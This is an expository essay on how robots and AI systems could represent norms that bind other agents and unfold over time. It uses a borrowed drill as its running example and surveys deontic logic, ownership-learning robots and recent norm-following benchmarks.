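# Norms about Other Agents and about Time in Machine Reasoning, with Borrowing and Returning as the Example

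## Rules about oneself, about others and about time

A norm is a rule that marks behaviour as obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and that people can break. "Wash your own dishes" is a norm in many shared kitchens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), an entry on the logic of duty and permission, traces comparisons between the obligatory and the necessary back to tenth-century Islamic thought. Computer scientists took up the subject much later, when robots and software began to act among people and had to follow their rules. Most robots that learn norms have so far learned only what they themselves may not do at a given moment. Learning a rule such as "whoever borrows a tool must return it by Friday" is more demanding, because the rule binds someone other than the robot and applies over days.

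### The basic terms

An obligation requires an action, such as locking the workshop if you are the last person out, and a prohibition forbids one, such as drilling after ten at night. The philosopher von Wright (1963) pointed out in *The Analysis of Norms* that each can be restated as the other, since a prohibition on doing something is an obligation not to do it.

A permission allows something, as in "guests may use the kettle." Von Wright called an act weakly permitted if no rule forbids it, and strongly permitted if, roughly, whoever makes the rules has considered the act and decided to allow it. If nobody in the house has ever thought about whether guests may use the bread machine, they may use it only in the weak sense. Simple systems often have only weak permission. The ownership robot built at Yale and described in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan,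 Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) treats every action as allowed unless it is explicitly banned. Von Wright also noticed that a permission can come with protection. If guests may use the kettle and nobody may stop them, they have what he called a right.

Permissions also have limits. In one example from *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests AI models as household robots over simulated weeks, the robot asks whether to clear away a cup, and the resident answers that the table will have a bit more room now. The right response is to clear that cup and leave everything else where it is.

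A violation is a failure to do what a norm requires or an act that it forbids, as when the last person out leaves the workshop unlocked. Whatever is necessary is also true, but an obligation can go unfulfilled, which separates a norm from a physical barrier. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018), a paper on supervising groups of software agents, distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, from sanctioning, which discourages it. Locking a cabinet is regimentation, while a fine or a cold word is a sanction. In *NormGym* (2026), a test of how AI agents learn the rules of an unfamiliar community, social norms classify behaviour as permissible or impermissible and depend on sanctioning, since people's reactions to violations sustain them.

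The bearer of a norm is the agent whose behaviour it governs, and the counterparty is the agent to whom the bearer owes the duty. If a babysitter has agreed to stay until eleven, the babysitter is the bearer and the parents are the counterparty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it, so the counterparty has a claim against the bearer. Rong and Ding (2025) explain in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* that when the bearer fails, the counterparty suffers the wrong or should receive compensation.

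Some everyday rules don't specify who has to carry them out. "The bins ought to be on the street by seven" describes a good state of affairs without assigning the job to anyone. In von Wright's example, the captain of an overloaded boat tells the passengers that someone ought to leave it. This doesn't order any particular passenger to leave. Von Wright argued that if the captain means it as an order to all of them, its subject is the group, which then has to decide who goes.

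Two more terms concern time. A history is the sequence of states and actions up to now. A carton of milk on the counter looks the same whether someone took it out a minute ago or left it there at breakfast, and only the history distinguishes the two cases. A Markov decision process is a model of choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the present state and action, and a reward that scores the results. A robot vacuum cleaner fits this model well, because where it will be in a second depends on where it is and which way it drives, however it got there. The milk fits less well, because whether to pour it away depends on how long it has stood there, which the present scene does not show. If someone wrote the time on the carton when they took it out, the present state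 would be enough. Much of the work on learning robots starts from Markov decision processes, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on norms for programs that learn by trial and reward, presents its definitions of compliance and violation alongside this model.

### A drill on loan

Suppose that Ana and Ben share a workshop, which a robot tidies every evening. On day 1 Ana lends Ben her drill, due back on day 5. To tidy sensibly, and to be of any use when something goes wrong, the robot would have to represent at least this much:

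- Ben may use the drill until the end of day 5.
- Nobody else may use it without leave.
- Ben must return the drill to Ana by the end of day 5.
- If Ben returns it late, he owes Ana some repair, such as an apology or a new drill bit.
- Ana can extend the loan.

Loans of this kind are stock examples in the logic of norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on deontic logic opens with the duty to return a friend's car by noon. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024), which presents a method for checking duties by computer, uses an example in which Yara borrows a hammer from Kai to repair a leaking shed and promises to return it before noon. Walking would get Yara there in time, but Yara has a duty to walk only if there is no other way to arrive before noon. Ben's duty likewise specifies the result but not how to achieve it, so a robot that expected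 the drill to be back on its usual hook should not record a breach when Ben hands it to Ana at the front door.

In von Wright's account of the parts of a norm, the sentence about returning the drill has a character (it is an "ought"), a content (returning the drill), a condition of application (Ben has the drill), a subject (Ben), an occasion (the days up to the deadline) and an authority (whoever issued it). Between friends, Ana sets the terms, so she is both authority and counterparty. If a workshop committee had set a five-day limit for all loans, the committee would be the authority, but Ben would still owe the drill to Ana.

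The sentence about repair depends on the one about returning. Repair is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that comes into force when someone has broken another duty. In *Directives and Norms*, the Danish legal philosopher Ross (1968) described this as a way to link norms into a system, with the violation of one norm as the condition of another. For example, a seller must deliver on time, and the law of damages separately sets out what the seller owes after failing to. A program that deleted Ben's duty to return once the deadline had passed would therefore have no basis for requiring the repair.

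Ana's ability to extend the loan is a normative power, the ability to create, change or end duties and permissions by an act. This makes it different from an obligation or a prohibition, and not quite a permission either. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), which describes eFLINT, a language for writing norms that a computer can process, separates powers from permissions because someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If Ana has promised her sister not to lend the drill beyond day 5, she ought not to extend the loan, but telling Ben to keep the drill until day 8 still moves his deadline. She could also end his duty to return the drill by giving it to him, just as the phone owner in an example from Rong and Ding can extinguish a claim over the phone by giving it away. A robot that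 stored "day 5" as a fixed fact would be wrong about Ben's duty in both cases.

### Whose behaviour, and over how long

These sentences differ in whose behaviour the norm governs and in whether a single moment is enough to judge it. The two differences are independent.

A temporal norm is one whose fulfilment or breach depends on a sequence of events, so the state of the workshop at a single instant is not enough to judge it. One instant is enough to see a violation if Carla, a third user, is drilling with Ana's drill and a correct register of owners and current loans shows no permission. The duty to return the drill, however, is temporal. On day 3 the drill is on Ben's bench, and he has neither kept the duty nor broken it. On day 6 the drill is on his bench again, which suggests he missed the deadline, but he may have returned it on day 4 and borrowed it again on the morning of day 6. Whether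 he met the original deadline depends on what happened between those two days.

Without the register, even Carla's case would depend on the past, since Ana might have given her permission yesterday. So "one moment suffices" always means one moment together with whatever the state already records, such as the time on the milk carton.

*The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) studies how to derive norms from records of behaviour. It defines a conditional norm as having three parts: a condition, a state that is obligatory or prohibited, and a deadline. For Ben, the condition is that Ana has lent him the drill, the obligatory state is that Ana has it back, and the deadline is the end of day 5. The paper defines violation as a property of a trace, which is a finite sequence of states.

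A temporal norm can apply on only one occasion. Von Wright discussed a stranger who must report to the police within a week of arriving in a country. The stranger can go at any time that week, but von Wright counted the week as one occasion made up of many shorter ones. Ben's duty also applies on a single occasion. By contrast, "Shut the window whenever it starts raining" is a standing norm, because it applies on an unlimited number of occasions.

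All four combinations of bearer and time occur in an ordinary workshop:

| | One moment suffices | It takes a sequence of events |
|---|---|---|
| **Binds the robot** | The robot may not pick up Ana's drill. | The robot must put the mop back after cleaning. |
| **Binds someone else** | Carla may not use the drill without leave. | Ben must return the drill by day 5. |

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) everyday tasks in 550 simulated scenes. In each scene, the model could reach its goal with or without breaking an unstated norm. When told only that the floor was dirty and that they should take a mop and clean it, the models never put the mop back. They did so in 10.7% of trials with a broad reminder and in 50% with the rule spelled out. The rate for washing up after a meal rose similarly, from zero without a reminder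 to 42.7% with the rule spelled out. Without a prompt, the models also kept out of other people's bedrooms in only 0.7% of trials, although that norm can be judged at a single moment. The results therefore don't show that duties which outlast the main task are harder. The episodes also had at most three rounds of planning, so they provide little evidence about duties that last for days.

Kim and colleagues tested newer models over longer stretches and found that they tended to do worse when they had to meet a request without breaking safety limits or household rules. When the models did follow a family's customs, they relied on the rules stated in the benchmark rather than on what they already knew. After the researchers reversed some of those rules, for instance by having children eat before elders, the models still passed 56 of the 57 cases they had passed before. Their robot also has to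 remember who owns which of several similar cups, as a robot in Ana's workshop would need to do. Both benchmarks, though, test only the robot's own behaviour.

Norms that bind other agents and can be checked at a single moment are familiar from work on monitoring. In *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015), a robot may not move into an office that another robot occupies. A monitor can check each move against the robots' positions at that instant.

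None of the sentences about the loan is specifically about the robot. Ben's permission and the ban on other users belong with the rules that can be judged from a single moment, while the rules about returning the drill and making up for lateness require the history. Ana's power to extend the loan does not fit in the table because it only changes the norms that govern conduct. What the robot should do, such as leaving the drill on Ben's bench on day 3, follows from these norms about other people.

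### Rules that look alike

Rules for a shared room often name people, so it is easy to misread whom they bind. Suppose a robot stores "do not pick up anything that belongs to Ana" as a rule for its own actions. The rule mentions Ana only as the owner. Only the robot can break it, which makes it a self-governing norm, and it does not apply to Ben if he walks off with Ana's drill. This can be hard to see in the notation. In the rule "forbid trash if ownedBy any", which the robot of Tan and colleagues can hold, "any" ranges over possible owners, while the agent doing the trashing is always the robot.

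The norm "Ben must return the drill to Ana by day 5" binds an agent other than the robot that stores it, but it applies only to Ben. If Ana lends Dan her saw the following week, a robot that has stored only this norm has no rule about Dan. It needs an agent-general norm, whose bearer is a variable, such as "Whoever borrows a tool must return it by the agreed day." Ross included both kinds in a table of norms, with John Smith's debt to James Brown as an example of the first and "If anyone borrows money he is required to repay it" as an example of the second.

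Von Wright and Ross disagreed about how to distinguish particular norms from general ones. Von Wright called a norm particular if it addressed one specified person, and general if it addressed everyone who fits a description. Ross objected that a description may fit only one person, and argued that the distinction should depend on whether the class of people is closed or open. "Everyone who had one of Ana's tools on day 3" is a closed class because its membership can never change, so a list of names could replace the description. "Whoever borrows a tool from Ana" is open because it can include people she has not met yet. Ross's test is more useful for a machine, because a robot that has compiled a long list of borrowers and their duties may appear to have the general rule until someone new borrows a tool.

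Ross added that the line between the person and the situation is partly arbitrary. "Borrowers must return what they borrow" means the same as "anyone, having borrowed something, must return it". A programmer can therefore make borrowing a condition of the rule and let the rule apply to anyone, including the robot. If the robot borrows Ana's drill to put up a shelf, it must return the drill on the agreed day, as Ben did.

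## Why norm-learning robots usually govern only their own actions

The ownership robot that Tan and colleagues built at Yale can learn not to throw away Ana's drill, but it cannot learn that Carla must leave the drill alone or that Ben must bring it back. It has no way to store a rule such as "anyone who has borrowed something must return it", which would apply to both Ben and the robot. It is limited by how it writes its rules, what people teach it and what it remembers. Most later robots share at least one of these limits.

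### What the Yale robot stores

The researchers had in mind a robot that works among other people's things. A robot that collects trash, for example, should discard an empty soda can but leave a cherished photograph, without anyone having to list every object in advance. They ran their system on Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The system keeps general rules, permissions for particular objects, and estimates of who owns what.

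Every general rule is a prohibition. In the notation of the programming language Prolog, the rule against throwing away things that have an owner looks like this:

`forbid(trash, O) :- ownedBy(O, A), isAgent(A)`

The sign ":-" means "if", so the robot may not throw away an object O if O belongs to A and A is an agent. This rule is a Horn clause, which has a single conclusion that follows whenever all the conditions hold. "Forbid trash if ownedBy any" is a shorter way to write the same clause. Other conditions can refer to an object's colour or the area it is in.

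The predicate "forbid" takes two arguments, the action and its target. The variable A appears only in the conditions, where it stands for an owner. Setting A to Carla forbids the robot from throwing away Carla's sander, but no value of A produces a rule about what Carla may throw away.

A database alongside the rules holds what people have told the robot about individual objects. These entries serve as examples to learn from and as exceptions to the rules. For instance, Blake might let the robot handle all his belongings except a favourite pencil. The robot checks the database before it acts.

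For each object, the robot stores the probability that each person owns it. These probabilities can add up to more than one, since two people can own something together. Suppose Alexis is the only person the robot is tracking, and the robot is 75% sure a wallet belongs to Alexis. The rule against throwing away owned things then applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. If that value is above the threshold the user has set for obeying rules, the robot leaves the wallet alone. Otherwise, it throws the wallet away.

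### Learning rules from corrections

Suppose a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and someone calls out, "Don't, that's Casey's!" As Tan and colleagues point out, the speaker conveys that the mug is Casey's and that this is why the robot must not pick it up. The robot therefore has to learn about both owners and rules from the same few words.

Tan and colleagues wrote four procedures for learning rules, one of which runs when somebody forbids an action on an object. Suppose Ana stops the robot from picking up her red drill. The robot starts with the unconditional rule "forbid pickUp", which would forbid it to pick up anything in the room. It then uses beam search to add conditions, keeping the most promising versions at each step. It looks for a version that still covers the drill but as few as possible of the objects people have let it pick up. If it is already allowed to pick up a red clamp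 that belongs to nobody, "if isColored red" scores badly and "if ownedBy Ana" scores well. "If it lies on the left bench" might score just as well, and the robot would need more examples to choose between the two. The robot adopts the best version if its score passes a threshold, and deletes any rule that has become redundant.

Another procedure runs when somebody allows an action that a rule forbids. If Ana says that the robot may pick up her blue clamp, the robot looks for a narrower rule that covers the clamp and as few other forbidden objects as possible, such as "Ana's things that are blue". It subtracts the narrower rule from the old one, so Ana's things that are not blue stay off limits.

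The remaining two procedures handle rules that people state outright. When the robot hears a new prohibition that its rules do not already cover, it first tries to narrow the prohibition to exclude objects that people have allowed. It does this because speakers leave things out, and "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it!" The robot also narrows a general permission so that it overrides as few known prohibitions as possible, then subtracts the permission from its existing rules. Tan and colleagues assumed that speakers rarely mean more than they say, so the robot does not read "my stuff" as "people's stuff" and needs examples from several owners before it generalises. It can then generalise from Ana's property to everyone's, but it has no corresponding way to generalise from its own conduct to everyone's.

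### Inferring an owner from a reprimand

To guess who owns an unclaimed object, the robot compares it to others whose owners are known. It uses a separate statistical classifier for each person, based on the object's position, its colour and when each person last handled it. The system uses other people's behaviour only here, as a clue to ownership. If Ben uses Ana's drill on day 3, the robot treats this as evidence that the drill is Ben's. Later work, including *Whose Is This?* (2026), has examined such guesses in settings where several people use and share the same things.

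A reprimand offers another route to the owner. If the robot has a rule against throwing away owned things, and someone stops it from throwing away a block, the block probably has an owner. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

P(A owns it | act forbidden) = P(act forbidden | A owns it) × P(A owns it) / P(act forbidden)

Suppose that Ana is the only possible owner, that the robot gives her a 0.5 chance of owning the block, and that there is an independent 0.3 chance that some other rule forbids throwing it away. The chance of a ban is 1 if the block is Ana's and 0.3 if it has no owner, so the overall chance is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The reprimand therefore raises the probability that Ana owns the block to 0.5/0.65, or about 0.77.

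Without the other rule, the denominator would be 0.5 and the result would be 1, because ownership would be the only possible explanation. If none of the robot's rules mentioned ownership, the reprimand would leave the estimate at 0.5. The inference is weaker with two possible owners. If Ana and Ben each have an independent 0.5 chance of owning the block and there is no other rule, the chance of a ban is 0.75, and the reprimand raises each person's chance of owning the block to about 0.67. The robot would then be certain that the block has an owner but would still consider Ana and Ben equally likely to own it.

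A surprising reprimand can also mean that the robot's rules are wrong. Under Tan and colleagues' rule of thumb, the robot looks for new rules if more than 10% of the permissions people have given conflict with its current ones. Otherwise it keeps its rules and revises its beliefs about owners. It never uses owners inferred this way to learn rules, because that would count its own conclusions as new evidence.

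### How well it learned

Tan and colleagues ran simulated tests with 20 coloured blocks and three agents. Each agent owned five blocks, and five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: do not throw away anything that has an owner, do not pick up anything that belongs to agent 2, and do not collect anything red. The researchers told it whether each action was allowed for all, half or a quarter of the blocks. In some runs the robot knew the owners for certain, and in others only with 40% to 80% certainty. The scores are the share of permissions that the learned rules predicted correctly, averaged over 100 trials.

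| Permissions given | Owners certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.995 | 0.889 |
| Half | 0.945 | 0.842 |
| A quarter | 0.787 | 0.761 |

A robot that learned nothing and allowed everything would score 0.583, so 0.761 is a modest gain. It would be correct for a quarter of the blocks when throwing things away and for three quarters of them for each of the other two actions. The F1 score, which measures how well the robot picks out the forbidden cases, was only 0.519 in the hardest condition. With so few examples, knowing the owners also made little difference.

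High accuracy did not guarantee that the robot had found the right rule. When the researchers read the learned rules, they were close in meaning to the originals only if the robot knew the owners and had at least half of the permissions. In other conditions, the robot often found different rules that happened to fit the blocks on the table but could fail as soon as someone added a new tool.

In another test, the robot had to collect everything, or throw everything away, without breaking the same three rules. It started without knowing the rules or who owned what, and the researchers corrected every mistake. When collecting, it made 6.30 mistakes on average, compared with 8.75 for a robot that treated every action as allowed. When discarding, it made 6.32, compared with 15. The gain was larger when discarding, where all 15 owned blocks were forbidden. Only red blocks and agent 2's blocks were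 forbidden when collecting, an average of 8.75 blocks.

The real Baxter showed similar abilities in a video. After a user told it "No Baxter, that's mine!", it cleared the workspace but left that user's other red objects where they were. A second user then ordered it to throw away one of the first user's things, and it refused and apologised. When the second user claimed to be its only owner, the robot obeyed.

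The robot's refusal governed only its own action, though it may look like a rule applied to another person. If the second user had thrown the object away, the robot would have recorded no violation. Tan and colleagues acknowledged that the system "can only learn norms that apply to its own actions". They called for agent-general norms, norms that run over time (such as those about borrowing), and richer concepts such as the rights and duties of owners.

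### Other systems that learn norms

Comparable systems from before and after this robot suggest that its limit is part of a wider pattern, with some exceptions, rather than an accident of design.

*Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, 2017) represents a norm as a marker (obligatory, forbidden or permitted), a context, an action and an interval showing how certain the learner is. "In the library, reading is permitted" might have the interval 0.8 to 0.95. The data came from people who looked at pictures of places and judged which actions were permitted there. About 42% thought that talking was permitted in the library. A simulated learner that always knew which room it was in reached an interval of 0.27 to 0.64 for talking. Another learner, which was unsure of its location near the boardroom door, mixed up evidence from the library and the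 boardroom and reached 0.57 to 0.78, which is above the human figure.

This notation also has no place for a norm's bearer. But because the respondents were thinking of people in general, the natural reading is that the norms apply to anyone in the room. Sarathy and colleagues' system is therefore a limited exception to the pattern. It could not express that a librarian may do something a visitor may not, or that Ben has a duty that Carla lacks.

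Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, used the same notation on Pepper, a humanoid robot, which they drove through ten locations on the Penn State campus. In each one, Pepper asked a person up to three yes-or-no questions about which of its six actions, such as talking loudly, listening and walking, were permitted there. It learned that it could talk loudly in a kitchen but not in a bathroom, classroom, library or office. The formula had not changed, but all the questions were about Pepper, so it learned rules only for itself. Ayub and Wagner left it to future work for the robot to use these norms in choosing what to do.

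Some recent household robots learn about ownership without learning rules. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shares the view from a user's smart glasses with a robot and asks the user about the objects in their hands. A typical answer is "This is my cup; I use it for coffee every morning." The robot stores each object's owner, usual use and usual place. *COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) gives a four-legged Spot robot a long-term memory of who did what with which object, where and when. The robot works out owners from this record when someone asks it to find, say, "my bottle".

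In Zhao and colleagues' test of unstated norms, only the AI planner's own acts counted. *NormGym*, another test of AI models, instead places a newcomer in a simulated community where one hidden norm binds everybody, and marks whoever breaks it with a red cross. Some of its 50 norms depend on earlier events. One kind requires an agent to visit a certain zone before sitting down, and another fixes the order in which people may claim seats.

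| System | What it learns or tests | Whom the rules bind | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarathy and colleagues, 2017 | Norms for a kind of place | Anyone there, by implication | No |
| Tan and colleagues, 2019 | Bans on handling objects | The robot | Only the last handling, as a clue to ownership |
| Ayub and Wagner, 2020 | Which of six actions a kind of room permits | The robot | No |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2026 | Compliance with unstated norms | The simulated robot | Up to three rounds of planning |
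| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Owners, uses and storage places | No rules | Routines, such as morning coffee |
| Huber and colleagues, 2026 | Owners | No rules | A dated record of events |
| *NormGym*, 2026 | A community's hidden norm | Every agent | Yes, for some norms |

In this small sample of seven systems, both physical robots that learned rules, Baxter and Pepper, learned rules only for their own actions. The two systems whose norms cover other agents, the one by Sarathy and colleagues and the one in *NormGym*, ran in simulation. None of the seven has a rule that both names the agent it binds and sets a deadline several days away, as Ben's duty requires.

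### Where the restriction comes from

A program cannot learn the norm "Carla may not use the drill" if its language for writing norms has no way to name the actor. Adding one is not difficult in itself. As early as 2015, *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* contained a rule about where "other robots" may move, but the norms were part of the monitor's specification, so the monitor did not have to learn them.

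Learning makes it harder to specify whose actions a norm governs. If a designer applied the Yale robot's rule "forbid pickUp if ownedBy Ana" to everyone, Ana would break it each time she picked up her own drill. The correct rule makes an exception for the owner and for anyone who has the owner's permission. The robot could not have learned this exception from its examples, because it owned nothing and every example was about the robot.

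The same difficulty affects any robot that learns from corrections. In all the earlier methods that *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reviews, a person gives feedback by moving the robot, for example by pushing its arm onto a better path, and the robot works out what the person wants. The paper adds a method in which the person rearranges the scene instead. This allows more kinds of correction, but the robot is still learning what it should do itself.

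Such data fit the hypotheses "I may not touch Ana's things" and "nobody may touch Ana's things without her permission" equally well, and more corrections of the same kind would not help to choose between them. Useful evidence is common in a workshop. For example, Ana might tell Carla to put the drill down, but the Yale robot has nowhere to record a remark addressed to Carla.

Robots that ask questions can also miss norms about other people's actions. Hu and colleagues' robot decides what to ask by listing the household tasks it can do with an object and checking which facts it still needs for them. It would ask where the drill belongs, because it may have to put the drill away. It would have reason to ask when Ben must return the drill only if the date affected one of its own tasks.

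Evidence about other people is also not enough by itself. In *NormGym*, the newcomer sees every agent's moves and every sanction, but the AI models tested learned most from their own violations, less from those of others, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol assumed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that contradicted this assumption without penalty, but revised it only after a sanction for a move of its own. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own experience.

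The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation in 55.3% of episodes on the layouts where it had learned the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 44.0% of episodes, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. Most of the difficulty therefore lay in working out the norm from what happened rather than in following it.

In a Markov decision process, the actions belong to one agent. If that agent is the robot, Ben's choices can appear only in the probabilities of what happens next. The model might include a 0.9 chance that the drill is back by day 5. It could predict that Ben will be late, but his lateness would be an event like rain, not a breach of a duty. Researchers have added temporal norms to such models, and these can supply the deadline, but they do not by themselves give Ben duties. The Yale robot did not use a Markov decision process. It checked its rules before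 each act, but it too applied them only to its own acts.

Some models have several decision-makers. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents act in a shared game and hold beliefs about which norms apply to all of them. *NormGym* defines what is permissible for each agent separately. But only sanctions against the newcomer itself reduce its reward, so what it learns about the others helps it only if that knowledge improves its own behaviour.

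The Yale robot's designers could certainly have drawn on the idea of a shared norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019), published soon afterwards by the same first author, treats norms as constraints that apply across people. Participants read about Bailey, who leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant, and Casey, who sees it. They thought a norm of returning trays less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey asked Bailey to take it back. The norm applies to Bailey, and the observer learns it from what Bailey and Casey do. But Tan and Ong were modelling human judgement, and their model includes no method for deciding when a robot should act, such as when to pick up a block.

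For each object, the Yale robot stores how likely each person is to own it now and when each person last touched it. On day 3, with the drill on Ben's bench, the robot can represent that Ana owns the drill, that Ben owns it, or that they own it together. It cannot record that Ana lent Ben the drill on day 1, or on what terms, so it cannot work out what Ben owes on day 5.

Huber and colleagues show how much a fuller record can add. They wrote 79 questions about one simulated day in a shared office, and their system answered all the ownership questions correctly. A language model given a flattened snapshot of the database answered none of them correctly, but it also had no tools for searching the data, so its failure cannot be attributed to the snapshot alone. A fairer comparison is with a version of the system that kept its other tools but could not look up past interactions. That version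 answered a third of the ownership questions correctly.

Even with a good memory, the system cannot represent a loan. It can conclude only that a person owns an object, that several people share it, or that the owner is unknown. It treats repeated direct use by one person as strong evidence of ownership, so if Ben used the drill for four days, the system would tend to conclude that it was his, or that it was shared if Ana had used it too.

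These causes reinforce one another, which may explain why the restriction has lasted. Huber and colleagues gave their robot a history but no rules to apply to it. *NormGym* has norms for everyone and plenty of evidence about them, but the models make little use of the evidence from other agents. A robot in Ana's workshop would need the notation, the evidence, the model of other agents and the memory together.

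### The case for the restriction

There is a reasonable argument for limiting a robot's norms to its own actions. A robot controls only what it does, so its beliefs about Ben's duty can matter only through actions such as fetching the drill, reminding Ben or telling Ana. A designer could therefore write the loan as instructions to the robot: leave the drill on Ben's bench until the end of day 5, do not hand it to Carla, and remind Ben on the last morning. These are all self-governing norms, and a robot that followed them would behave well throughout the loan.

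The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to rewrite the instructions for each loan. If Ana extends the deadline to day 8, the instructions about the bench and the reminder both have to change because Ben's duty has changed. Ana could do this herself for a single drill, but in a workshop with forty tools and a dozen borrowers, the robot would have to derive its own instructions, which would require a representation of what each borrower owes. The argument works best where other people's duties are few and stable.

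Mistakes are a stronger reason for caution. If the Yale robot wrongly concludes that it may not touch a block, the block stays on the table. If it wrongly concludes that it may touch one, the owner can see the arm move and stop it, and the robot learns from the correction. A false belief that Carla broke a rule has no such safeguard, because she may never find out about it, or may find out only when the robot reports her to Ana. In the hardest of the simulated tests, the robot's rules were wrong about roughly one permission in four. That error rate may be tolerable for a supervised robot tidying blocks, but rules this unreliable would be a poor basis for accusing people.

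To judge people's conduct over several days, a robot also has to record it. Huber and colleagues stored numerical descriptions of people's faces and bodies so that their robot could recognise them again, and they obtained consent from everyone involved. A visitor to Ana's workshop might not have consented to this. A robot that keeps only rules for its own behaviour does not need a record of who was in the room.

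Robots also still have much to learn about their own conduct. Zhao and colleagues sorted their planners' failures by cause and found that, as the prompts became more explicit, the share of trials in which the planner failed to recognise the relevant norm fell from 47.3% to 12.5%. But the share in which it sacrificed either the norm or the task to satisfy the other rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. A developer could reasonably want to fix these failures before using the same models to keep track of Ben.

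Learning to judge others might help a machine govern itself. *NormGym* trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, in several ways and then tested it on norms it had not seen. Without training, the model never completed a task without a violation. Practice in choosing permissible actions alone raised its success rate to 2.0%, while practice in judging other agents' actions alone left it at zero. Both kinds of practice together raised it to 13.7%. The test used 17 unseen norms with three episodes each, so the difference is about seven successes against one, which is suggestive at best. After the training, the model still hardly ever revised its beliefs in response to what other agents did.

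## Representing what other agents must do

The smallest fix to the two-argument rules of Tan and colleagues is to add the actor as a third argument. `forbid(carla, use, drill)` then applies to Carla, and `forbid(robot, pickUp, drill)` applies to the robot. The change takes a few lines of code, but the machine then has to tell people apart, decide who caused an event, and sometimes judge whether that person knew of the duty.

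### From a name to a role

To apply a rule about Carla, the robot must recognise her, even when she comes back wearing goggles. If it mistakes her for Ana, the drill's owner, it misses a violation, and if it mistakes Ana for her, it wrongly reports a violation when Ana uses her own drill.

Putting a variable in place of the name turns the rule into an agent-general norm:

`forbid(X, use, O) :- ownedBy(O, A), X ≠ A, not allows(A, X, use, O)`

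In words, X may not use an object that belongs to someone else unless the owner has allowed it. The rule covers Carla, the robot and anyone who arrives later. It can produce false violations, because "not" in Prolog means only that the program cannot prove something. If Ana gave Ben permission while the robot was charging in another room, the robot has no record of it, and the program wrongly concludes that Ben broke the rule.

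Many duties come with a role. Without its deadline, the rule "whoever has borrowed an object must return it to the lender" can be written as `must(X, return, O, A) :- lent(A, O, X)`. A person is a borrower only in relation to a particular lender and object, so Ben can owe Ana a drill while she owes him a saw. The robot has to record these relations and notice when they end. Friends, teachers and supervisors also have duties, and *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) examines how far people will extend such duties to AI systems in those roles.

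When Ana lets Ben use the drill, she makes an exception for one person. Tan and colleagues had such cases in mind, since they wanted a robot to distinguish a tool that nobody owns from one that a collaborator has temporarily shared. They also noted that lawyers often treat ownership as a set of rights and duties that several people can divide among themselves. Ana can therefore still own the drill while Ben has the right to use it.

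Most of the difficulty lies in the predicate `allows`. *When Exceptions are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019) uses tort law to classify the ways one person's consent can justify or excuse another's act. Actual consent is a state of mind, so it exists if Ana is willing, whether she says "take the drill" or just holds it out. Consent is apparent if Ana is not willing but Ben reasonably believes she is, perhaps because people in this workshop always borrow what lies on the shared bench. It is presumed if Ben knows she has not agreed but has good reason to think she would, as when a pipe bursts and he needs the drill at once. Actual consent makes the act rightful, while apparent consent only excuses an act that is still wrong. A robot can never observe Ana's willingness directly, and it loses these distinctions if it stores consent as a single yes or no.

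### Who brought it about

Suppose the workshop forbids leaving tools out in the rain, and Ana's drill is lying in a puddle. The rule now has a place for an actor, but we can't tell from the drill in the puddle who left it there.

Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, designed a logic for simulated societies whose members react to one another's violations. The logic records which agent violated which norm and when, whereas some earlier logics marked a whole state of the world as being in violation or not. Ben's overdue drill and Dan's overdue saw are therefore separate entries, and so are two late returns by Ben.

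Their logic also labels each change from one state to the next with the agents who control it. An agent's action violates a prohibition only if that agent saw to it that the forbidden thing happened. If Dan carried the drill outside, Dan committed the violation, even though Ben had borrowed the drill.

Omissions are harder to attribute because there is no event to trace to anyone. In this logic, an agent violates a norm by omission if the deadline arrives and the required thing has not happened. Mellema and Dignum did not model what agents are able to do, so if Dan hid the drill on day 4, a designer who wanted to excuse Ben would have to write the excuse into the norm.

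### Seeing to it that

The phrase "sees to it that" comes from a family of logics called STIT, after the phrase's initials. In the version by Rong and Ding, every agent has a set of available actions at each moment, and each action rules out some of the ways the world could continue. Agent b sees to it that p, written `[b]p`, if p is true in every continuation that b's action leaves open.

The operator `O_b` stands for what b ought to do. At every moment, at least one of b's available actions is allowed. `O_b[b]p` means that b ought to see to it that p, and it is true if every allowed action secures p. The operator has the subscript b because different agents can have different duties at the same moment.

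On the evening of day 5, Ben can take the drill to Ana's door or stay at home, and Ana can answer the door or not. STIT logic assumes that every combination of choices is possible, which gives four outcomes, and Ana ends up holding the drill in only one of them. If Ben goes to her door, she may still not answer. So Ben alone cannot see to it that Ana has the drill, though the two of them can do it together.

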